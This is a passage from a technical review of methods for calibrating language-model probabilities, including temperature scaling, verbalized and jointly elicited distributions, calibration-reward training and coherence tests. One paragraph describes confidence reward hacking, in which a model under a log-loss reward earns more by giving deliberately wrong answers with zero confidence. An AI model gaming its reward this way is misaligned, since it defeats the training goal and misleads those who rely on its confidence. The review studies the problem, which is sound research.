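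The power rule also uses an exponent, but chooses it so that each question's probabilities sum to 1. In temperature scaling, division makes them sum to 1, so the exponent can be fitted to the model's past answers, much as Goto and colleagues fitted one exponent to each bookmaker's football odds. In the running example, A's probability is 0.35 with a $T$ of 2, 0.45 with a $T$ of 1 and 0.62 with a $T$ of 0.5. A $T$ of 0.34 reproduces the power rule's 0.74. Whenever the raw total is above 1, the power rule gives a sharper distribution than division does, even if the model's past answers show that the distribution should be flatter.

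Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability. With two options, it also preserves the order of confidence across questions, so the AUROC stays the same. With more options, that order can change. For example, suppose the top answer to one question has probability 0.60 against a single alternative at 0.40, and the top answer to another has 0.55 against three alternatives at 0.15 each. At $T = 0.5$, the first rises to 0.69 and the second to 0.82.

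The corrections can be large. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open-weight models answer A or B on whether to flag content from seven safety benchmarks. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 2.7, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and at 9.0 it becomes 0.62.

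Temperature can also improve the calibration of confidence measured by repeated sampling, according to *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling*. Here the temperature acts while the model writes, and raising it makes the sampled answers more varied, which lowers the share that agree.

### Probabilities that a model writes out

Researchers can't see the token probabilities of some commercial models. Hu, for example, could not report letter probabilities for GPT-5.4-mini because OpenAI's interface hides them. Researchers can still ask such a model to write out a probability for every option and then fit a temperature to those numbers.

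Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, point out a mistake that is easy to make here. Standard temperature scaling applies softmax to its input, on the assumption that the input consists of logits. If the input is already a list of probabilities, the calculation at $T=1$ is $e^{p_i}/\sum_j e^{p_j}$. Each $p_i$ is between 0 and 1, so each $e^{p_i}$ is between 1 and $e$, and with $K$ options

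$$\frac{1}{K-1+e} \;\le\; q_i \;\le\; \frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

A stated distribution of [0, 1] becomes [0.269, 0.731]. With 60 options, an answer that the model states with complete certainty gets only 0.044.

This flattening also makes the fitted temperature misleading. In one test on film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1. The extra softmax made them look underconfident, so the fitted temperature was 0.31.

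Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking logarithms first, which they call the invert softmax trick. They estimate each logit as

$$z_i = \ln p_i + c, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \ln p_j$$

The constant $c$ cancels in the softmax, so the result is the earlier formula with $p_i^{1/T}$. The division at the end of that formula also makes the probabilities sum to 1 when the stated ones don't. A stated probability of exactly 0 has no logarithm, so the researcher has to replace it with a small number, and the choice of number can greatly affect the log loss.

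They tested the method with Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative (IMDB), choosing one of six emotions for a sentence (Emotion), and choosing one of 60 intents for a request to a digital assistant (Massive). For each model and task, they fitted a temperature on about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples and applied it to a separate test set.

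| Task | Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Fitted $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Claude 2 | 93.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 1.12 |
| IMDB | Claude 3 Sonnet | 94.2% | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.64 |
| IMDB | Mixtral | 93.2% | 0.034 | 0.018 | 1.39 |
| Emotion | Claude 2 | 54.9% | 0.071 | 0.033 | 1.26 |
| Emotion | Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.0% | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.83 |
| Emotion | Mixtral | 51.4% | 0.169 | 0.049 | 1.75 |
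| Massive | Claude 2 | 73.6% | 0.145 | 0.072 | 1.53 |
| Massive | Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.2% | 0.111 | 0.078 | 1.67 |
| Massive | Mixtral | 68.9% | 0.153 | 0.100 | 1.65 |

The ECE fell in all nine cases. More than 95% of the Claude models' lists summed to exactly 1 on IMDB and Emotion, but fewer did on Massive, which has 60 options. For Mixtral, the figures were 75% on IMDB, 74% on Emotion and 58% on Massive.

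The correction a model needs can differ between tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident about film reviews (IMDB) and overconfident about intents (Massive). If it assigns 0.90 to one of two options, the temperature fitted on IMDB raises this to 0.97, while the one fitted on Massive lowers it to 0.79.

Its result on Emotion also shows why ECE is a poor guide by itself. The ECE halved, but the log loss rose from 2.106 to 2.301, probably because a temperature below 1 makes small probabilities smaller, which increases the log loss whenever one of them belongs to the right answer. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, argue that when ECE and a proper scoring rule rank two systems differently, we should use the ranking from the proper scoring rule.

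A fitted temperature can erase most of the differences in confidence between answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the logarithm method to the stated confidence of a model trained with reinforcement learning. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 47.9, which put every answer's confidence between roughly 0.50 and 0.62. A stated confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.52, and only values extremely close to 1 can reach the top of the range.

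### How post-training changes letter probabilities

Researchers have observed overconfidence in chat models since at least 2022. That year, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model tuned on human feedback needed its probabilities flattened, unlike its pretrained version. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) recorded a similar loss of calibration after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

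One explanation is that pretraining minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, and some later training doesn't. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts (2025)* tests this by comparing a pretrained model with two tuned versions. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes log loss on example answers, left the model fairly well calibrated. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones and isn't based on a proper scoring rule, left it significantly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation (2026)* notes that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

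Recent comparisons mostly confirm the pattern. Across six pairs of models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The chat template, which marks whose turn it is, added another 2.7 points to ECE. In three comparisons in *Calibration without Ground Truth (2026)*, tuning raised accuracy by about five points and ECE from 0.031 to 0.127, from 0.021 to 0.253, and from 0.053 to 0.166.

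Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared the probabilities from pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question, although Mistral's models were an exception. Müller and colleagues warn that ECE can miss this, as it does with the forecaster who gives every answer 0.6.

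The pattern isn't universal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models (2025)* reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their pretrained versions at every size, using three measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for the chat version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty (2026)* found that instruction tuning worsened results on many measures for multiple-choice questions but improved some for other kinds of questions. So a researcher has to measure the direction of the error for each model and format.

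*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) studied the probability that 15 chat models assigned to their top answer option. These probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. But in models that did well on the questions, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and the probabilities of more accurate models separated the two better.

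Fitting is well suited to scores whose ordering is informative but whose scale is wrong, because a correction learned from outcomes can make use of that ordering. Plaut and colleagues used a small number of labelled questions to choose a probability below which the model should abstain, and this improved its performance without any conversion.

### Option probabilities after a chain of thought

Reasoning models pose another problem because they often write the answer in their reasoning before selecting a letter. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but they found that a phrase such as "the answer should be: C" in the reasoning strongly biased the probability of the final letter.

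A temperature can lower a probability of 0.9999 to the model's average accuracy, but it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones if their logits don't already differ.

Reasoning models differ a lot in this respect. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave its letter nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at greater length, and their probabilities stayed spread out. These two were calibrated about as well as the pretrained models, or better. The differences were between developers rather than model sizes, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods caused them, but they couldn't test this.

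Hu found a clear improvement in one case. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 on the moderation task. A version trained to reason, with its letter probabilities taken after the reasoning, had an ECE of 0.109.

Another approach is to take the probabilities before the reasoning is complete. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, cut off the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and fitted a temperature to the letter probabilities at that point. This worked less well on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, because the models had often not yet settled on an answer. The AUROC was about 0.52 at 95%, barely better than guessing, and 0.58 after the reasoning ended. The result of the conversion therefore also depends on when the scores are taken.

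Reasoning can also make models underconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, pretrained models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on one set of maths problems and overconfident on another, so a temperature that corrected the overconfidence would make the underconfidence worse.

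### Using a temperature on new questions

A fitted temperature is useful only if it works on questions whose answers the researcher doesn't know. Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested this in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021) with UnifiedQA, a model tuned to answer questions. They fitted a temperature to its answer-string probabilities on seven multiple-choice datasets and applied it to others. The best temperature for the new datasets was 1.13, so the fitted one, 1.35, made the probabilities too flat. It still lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.049 on those datasets and from 0.144 to 0.075 on a harder set of questions.

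Newer work is more pessimistic. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling (2026)* describes the learned temperature as highly specific to its dataset and concludes that each dataset needs its own, which is a problem for models that answer questions on any subject. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and subject matter are the same in fitting and in use. Researchers don't always refit, however. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change (2025)* fitted a temperature of 3.3 to Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions about latitude and used it in all the other experiments.

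Using one model's temperature for another is no safer. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), two models answered yes/no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE and Brier score of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but made less difference to Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated.

Fitting one number takes relatively few labels, but more than a handful. In the example with 0.97 for every top answer, suppose the true accuracy is 70% and the researcher has 100 labelled questions. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 65% or 75%. The fitted temperature would then be 2.66 or 2.08, and the converted probability would be off by five points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Kumaran used 500 or 1,000 questions per dataset.

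Fitting the conversion is harder for questions with no known answers, such as forecasts of future events or open problems in science. Two recent papers try to calibrate models without known answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* lowered one measure of calibration error for tuned models in all nine combinations of model and dataset it tested. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained version of a model to correct the tuned one. This method assumes that the pretrained model is well calibrated on the questions of interest, and it requires access to that model, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

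### One temperature for every question

Even on familiar questions, a single temperature can leave large errors that the overall ECE doesn't show. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to its answers in both history and chemistry, and is right 95% of the time in history and 45% in chemistry. If the two subjects are equally common, its accuracy is 70%, and the fitted temperature turns every 0.97 into 0.70. The ECE over all the questions is now zero, but the probabilities are 25 points too low in history and 25 too high in chemistry. *Reasoning about Uncertainty (2025)* found that reasoning models were much better calibrated where they were more accurate, which is a reason to expect such differences.

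A temperature also can't correct a bias toward a particular answer. On Hu's moderation task, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content. Raising the temperature moves the probability of "flag" toward 0.50 but never past it, so the model still flags the same items.

A natural extension is to fit a constant $b_i$ for each answer as well:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}\,e^{b_i}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}\,e^{b_j}}$$

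Contextual calibration divides each option's probability by the probability the model gives that option on a content-free question. This is the special case in which $T$ is 1 and $b_i$ is $-\ln p_i^{\text{N/A}}$. Here the researcher instead learns the constants $b_i$ from labelled examples. Unlike a temperature, these constants can change which option ranks first, so they can improve accuracy.

Estienne and colleagues compared these methods on five text classification tasks with between 2 and 77 labels. Before any correction, the class probabilities of a small Llama model had a higher log loss on four of the five tasks than always reporting the overall frequency of each label would have. Adding a constant for each label worked significantly better than temperature alone. After they fine-tuned the model on each task, temperature alone was enough. They infer that much of the original error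 came from wrong assumptions about how common each label was, which fine-tuning had corrected. They had to fit the temperature on examples held out from fine-tuning, because the model was already well calibrated on its training examples.

The constants make sense when an answer means the same thing in every question, as "positive" does in questions about film reviews, or when the model favours a particular letter. They don't help with an ordinary quiz, where the text of the options changes from question to question.

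More flexible corrections haven't done clearly better. Estienne and colleagues also tried a method that predicts a separate temperature for each input, but it did significantly worse than a single temperature with label constants. Jiang and colleagues trained decision trees that used the confidence, the length of the question and the spread of the probabilities. On new multiple-choice datasets, the trees reduced the ECE less than a single temperature did. On new datasets where the answer had to be found in a passage, they did slightly better, reducing it from 0.114 to 0.103, while the temperature reduced it to 0.107.

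None of these methods uses the raw total of separate yes/no scores, because the division removes it. In the DINCO experiments, that total helped identify wrong answers. A researcher with labels could combine the two approaches by fitting a temperature that depends on the total, then test whether this lowers log loss on new questions.

### Accuracy or credence

The main objection to fitting is that it matches probabilities to how often answers are correct, so it recovers the model's accuracy and not necessarily its credence. In the coin example, where the model's credence in heads is 0.80, a conversion fitted to the results of many tosses would give 0.70. That number is better for betting on the coin, but it isn't the model's credence. Similarly, if a model's credence in its answers really was 97% and it was right 70% of the time, fitting would give 0.70, and the converted numbers would not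 show that the model had been overconfident.

Fitting a temperature may recover a model's credences as well as calibrate its probabilities. Post-training may distort the scale of the probabilities without changing the credences, and if so, a temperature that reverses the distortion would recover them. Kadavath and colleagues' result fits this account, since a single temperature largely restored calibration on three different evaluations, and separate mistaken beliefs about many subjects would be unlikely to all need the same correction. But a general tendency to be too sure would also need the same correction everywhere, so we can't tell from the labelled answers whether a model has distorted scores or overconfident beliefs.

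Kumaran's experiments give some reason to distinguish the two targets. Four models answered questions without reasoning, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to stand by each answer or reply "I don't know". After temperature scaling, the letter probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. But stated confidence usually predicted a model's later choice better than it predicted correctness, and it contained information about that choice that the letter probabilities lacked. If a model's willingness to stand by an answer is evidence of its credence, choosing the score and conversion that best match an answer key could discard some of that evidence.

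## Asking the model for the whole distribution

In the running example, B might score 0.60 because it is a serious alternative to A, or because the model has little information about B and none that counts against it. A formula that uses only the scores treats both cases alike, but a model that compares the four answers might be able to distinguish them. Some researchers therefore have the model produce the probabilities itself. In this method, called joint elicitation, they tell the model to reason about all the possible answers first and then give probabilities that sum to 1.

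If the model follows the instruction, its numbers already sum to 1, so the researcher leaves them unchanged and sets $q_i = s_i$. This assumes that the reasoning moves the numbers towards the model's credences, but the model could instead be writing round figures that happen to add up to 1.

### From several guesses to a full distribution

The idea developed from a simpler request in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), where Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked models for several guesses with a probability for each. This borrows a remedy for human overconfidence, which is to make people consider alternatives. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Jhang reports that asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered its ECE on the SciQ and TruthfulQA question sets but raised it on TriviaQA.

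That request doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) adds this requirement and compares three prompts, all of which ask for step-by-step reasoning first. The single-answer prompt then asks for one answer and a confidence in it, the two-guess prompt for the two best guesses with a probability for each, and the distribution prompt for all possible answers with probabilities that sum to 1.

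A nine-option question about advertising rules illustrates the difference. The single-answer prompt gave a confidence of 0.98. The two-guess prompt gave 0.95 for the same option and 0.35 for another. These add up to 1.30, although only one option can be right. The distribution prompt gave 0.60 for the first option, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for three others, and 0.02 for each of the remaining five.

A model can't list every possible answer to an open-ended question, so the distribution prompt asks for fewer than five candidates plus "None of the above", whose probability covers every answer the model left out.

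The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and two medical sets, MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA. The open questions came from HotpotQA, without its supporting paragraphs, and MedCaseReasoning, where the task is to diagnose a clinical case. The table gives the average ECE for each group.

| Model | Questions | Single answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
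| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-30B | Multiple-choice | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-30B | Open | 0.519 | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple-choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multiple-choice | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.094 |

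The distribution prompt had the lowest ECE in every row. For each model and group, accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between prompts, so the better calibration didn't come from worse answers. The distribution prompt also had the highest AUROC in every row, so it did more than lower every confidence. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose from 0.648 with a single answer to 0.760 with the distribution prompt.

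The effect differs between easy and hard questions, which the averages don't show. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, its ECE fell from 0.564 with a single answer to 0.290 with a distribution. On MedQA, where it was right 94% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.073, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.029 to 0.096. The distribution prompt seems to lower confidence in general, which reduces ECE most where a model is badly overconfident and raises it where the model was already close to calibrated.

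The prompt also failed on competition mathematics. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-4B's ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305 and its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a derivation usually leads to one result, so the model has no plausible alternatives to compare. On a trivia question, by contrast, the model may generate several candidate answers before choosing one.

### Who should make the total 1

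Wang, Ma and Liu expected the instruction to work better than dividing by the total afterwards, because a model can change some numbers and not others. To test this, they removed the instruction, collected probabilities that could have any total, and applied the proportional rule to them. The table shows the Brier score of the top answer (lower is better).

| Model | Questions | Model makes the total 1 | Any total | Any total, then divided |
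|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MedQA | 0.173 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.174 | 0.250 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedXpertQA | 0.395 | 0.721 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-4B | MedCaseReasoning | 0.330 | 0.485 | 0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | MedQA | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4.1 | MedXpertQA | 0.309 | 0.471 | 0.244 |
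| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.221 |
| GPT-4.1 | MedCaseReasoning | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Averaged over the three multiple-choice sets, division gives Qwen3-4B a better Brier score than the model's own normalization (0.199 against 0.247), but entirely because of MedXpertQA. In seven of the ten rows, having the model make the total 1 worked better than division.

Wang, Ma and Liu attribute the exceptions to question difficulty. On hard questions, the models gave similar confidence to many options, so division produced a flat distribution with a low top probability, which suited their low accuracy. Qwen3-4B was right on only 18.5% of MedXpertQA questions in this condition. Assigning a probability of 0.185 to each of its answers would have given a Brier score of 0.151, better than either method. The good result for division is therefore weak evidence that it recovered the model's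 underlying probabilities.

Division's effect on AUROC also depended on the question type. It raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750 on multiple-choice questions but lowered it from 0.733 to 0.674 on open ones. The same happened with Qwen3-4B, whose AUROC on open questions fell from 0.693 to 0.636, compared with 0.681 when the model normalized the numbers itself. Division may lower AUROC on open questions because the model chooses how many candidates to list, and the result of division depends on that number.

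Removing "none of the above" hurt calibration more for the weaker model, Qwen3-4B. Its ECE on open questions rose from 0.331 to 0.501, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.100 to 0.126.

### Training with a calibration reward

Training can improve a model's ability to judge its own answers, while a prompt can only use the ability it already has. Reinforcement learning assigns a numerical reward to each answer a model produces and adjusts the model to increase that reward. For questions with known answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does not train the model to indicate when it is guessing.

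Damani and colleagues add a penalty for poor calibration, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

This is correctness minus the Brier score. One might worry that a model could earn more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong with a confidence of zero, which would be perfectly calibrated. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

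$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This reward is larger for more likely answers, so the model should still give its most likely answer.

Log loss lacks this protection, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. With $q=p$, correctness minus log loss has an expected value of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. An answer with an even chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 scored by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour confidence reward hacking and shows that some rewards produce it on practical datasets.

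Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that often lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. With the correctness reward alone, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37. With RLCR, the ECE was 0.03 and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with the correctness reward alone). On six other datasets, the ECE averaged 0.40 before this training, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with RLCR. The improvement carried over to new kinds of questions, but the model's confidence on them was still far from accurate.

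The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained only for correctness, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The proof describes the best possible outcome of training but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that in overconfident models, changes that increase accuracy tend to worsen calibration. It proposes separate training signals for the answer and the confidence.

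Wang, Ma and Liu combined RLCR with each of their prompts. For the distribution prompt, they applied the reward to the top answer and gave a reward of −1 to any output whose probabilities didn't sum to 1. After training, Qwen3-4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.318 with a single answer, 0.261 with two guesses and 0.180 with a distribution. On open questions, the figures were 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093. Training on mathematics also repaired most of the damage on OlympiadBench, where the distribution prompt reached an accuracy of 74.0% and an ECE of 0.205.

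Like fitting a temperature, RLCR requires known answers. It rewards the model for stating probabilities that match its accuracy, regardless of its credences before training.

### A few favourite numbers

Models commonly output only a few round values, as Qwen does. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

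Reasoning models round their stated probabilities less often than chat models do. Michael and colleagues devised a test called LifeEval, in which a model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex who has reached a given age will die, then states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. Chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases and reasoning models in 61.1%. The average correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

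When the probabilities must sum to 1, rounding and the number of options can together limit the top probability, however confident the model is. If a question has nine options and a model uses only multiples of 5%, giving eight of them the smallest nonzero value leaves 60% for the ninth. To give its top option more than 60%, the model has to give at least one other option zero, and that option may turn out to be right.

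One remedy is a coarser scale. Dai and Wang found that confidence from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence from 0 to 100 in all the models they compared. Their measure is relative to the model's ability at the task, and a score of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information available. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 with the coarser scale. Changing the ends of the scale was less successful. With a minimum of 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

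Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recover finer values from the token probabilities of the digits. They take the average tens digit and the average units digit, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95. If it gave the tens digit probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8, and the units digit probabilities of 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0, the probability-weighted average is 88 + 3.5, or 91.5. On the sentiment test SST-2, this averaging raised the number of distinct confidence values from Qwen3-32B from 8 to 630. A user who wanted 98% accuracy could then discard the least confident 28.1% of predictions instead of 39.7%. But calibration hardly changed, as the average ECE over four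 datasets went from 0.235 to 0.234. If a researcher applied the method to a whole distribution, the averages might no longer sum to 1.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Stated probabilities also depend on how the researcher asks for them. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how stable stated confidence is under two kinds of rewording. Models scored 0.986 when the request for an answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a prompt's tone can raise confidence without making it more informative. Telling a model to reflect its internal probabilities did not make its stated confidence track them.

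*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that a new prompt usually changes the answer as well as the confidence in it, so such comparisons need care. This applies to the three prompts that Wang, Ma and Liu compared, but the prompts had similar accuracies, which suggests that changes in the answers can't explain much of the result.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on expressions such as "probable". When the models had to give a reason, each model's answers varied less, but the differences between models grew. So if a model gives similar numbers each time it explains its answer, that is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

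Jhang tested how asking for several estimates at once affects the answers of 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model read short scenes and stated the probability of a hypothesis before and after reading a sentence that should raise or lower it. In one condition it gave a single estimate, and in the other, five candidate estimates with weights that summed to 1, which Jhang averaged. The five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But in most set-ups it also made the probabilities move less in response to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. Nobody knows how far they should have moved, so the smaller response could be an improvement or a loss.

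Jhang also presented the new sentence either as something the model had learned or as something "someone said". The second wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. This may be reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models a share's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate prompts, for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, which were all the combinations of four ranges. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers about ten times less coherent. Its answers also became much less coherent when the prompt gave it the helpful-sounding advice to count how often past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions.

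### Coherence by arithmetic

Wang and Stengel-Eskin raised a more basic concern about joint elicitation, which is that a model can make its probabilities sum to 1 by simple arithmetic.

The advertising question in Wang, Ma and Liu shows this happening. The model first wrote 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for four options and 0.00 for the other five. It then raised those five to 0.05 so that every option had some probability, which brought the total to 1.15. After writing that this was too high, it cut them to 0.02, which made the total exactly 1. The favourite's 0.60 never changed, whereas the proportional rule would have lowered it to 0.52. The final 0.02s reflect the need to remove 0.15 more than any judgement about those five options. The 0.60 came before this arithmetic and was far below the 0.98 from the single-answer prompt. Comparing the options seems to have lowered the favourite's probability,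 while the sum rule affected mainly the unlikely ones.

In other cases, making the confidences sum to 1 harms calibration. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to outputs with three answers and a confidence in each. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have totalled well below 1. They still summed to about 1, even after training. The model's top answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. The prompt had no "none of the above" option to take the remaining probability, and adding one might have helped.

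A sample output for a patient with a fever who was coughing blood shows the same pattern. The model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. These add up to 1 and leave nothing for any other illness, although the dataset allowed several correct diagnoses and the total could exceed 1.

Asking about a statement and its negation in separate prompts can reveal incoherence that a single list of probabilities hides. Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B write probabilities for both "yes" and "no" in each reply, and rescaled each pair to sum to 1. One prompt asked whether a label applied and another asked whether it did not apply, so the two "yes" probabilities should also have summed to 1. Their sum differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. In 57 of 480 pairs, the model gave the statement and its negation probabilities that were both above 50% or both below it.

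However, arithmetic can't explain every total near 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several separate answers to each question from their RLCR model, averaged the confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. On HotpotQA these totals clustered tightly around 1, even though the model never saw its other answers. The reward may explain this. It trains the model to match each confidence to the answer's chance of being right, and because the true chances of rival answers can't total more than 1, this also pushes the total towards 1 or less. On unfamiliar datasets the totals rose above 1, though less than they did for the model trained only on correctness.

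Andrews and Sarkar use a stricter test, with 14 events that include combinations of ranges as well as single ranges. A model's probabilities for four single ranges might sum to 1, but in a separate prompt it might give "either of the middle two" a probability that differs from the sum of those two. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167.

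Incoherence here is the largest change that any single probability needs to reach the nearest coherent forecast. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent even without access to its other answers, but it was given the same 60 returns each time and may have repeated much the same calculation.

Andrews and Sarkar also warn that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Still, the more coherent of their 15 models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score.

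## What the betting comparisons show and whether they carry over

A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong, so we also have to check a conversion rule's probabilities against actual outcomes. Sports betting provides plenty of data for this, because bookmakers publish odds on thousands of matches a year and the results are soon known. Researchers have used these records to compare the proportional rule with rules that reduce the probabilities of unlikely outcomes more than it does, and the proportional rule has usually performed very slightly worse.

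### What bets on outsiders lose

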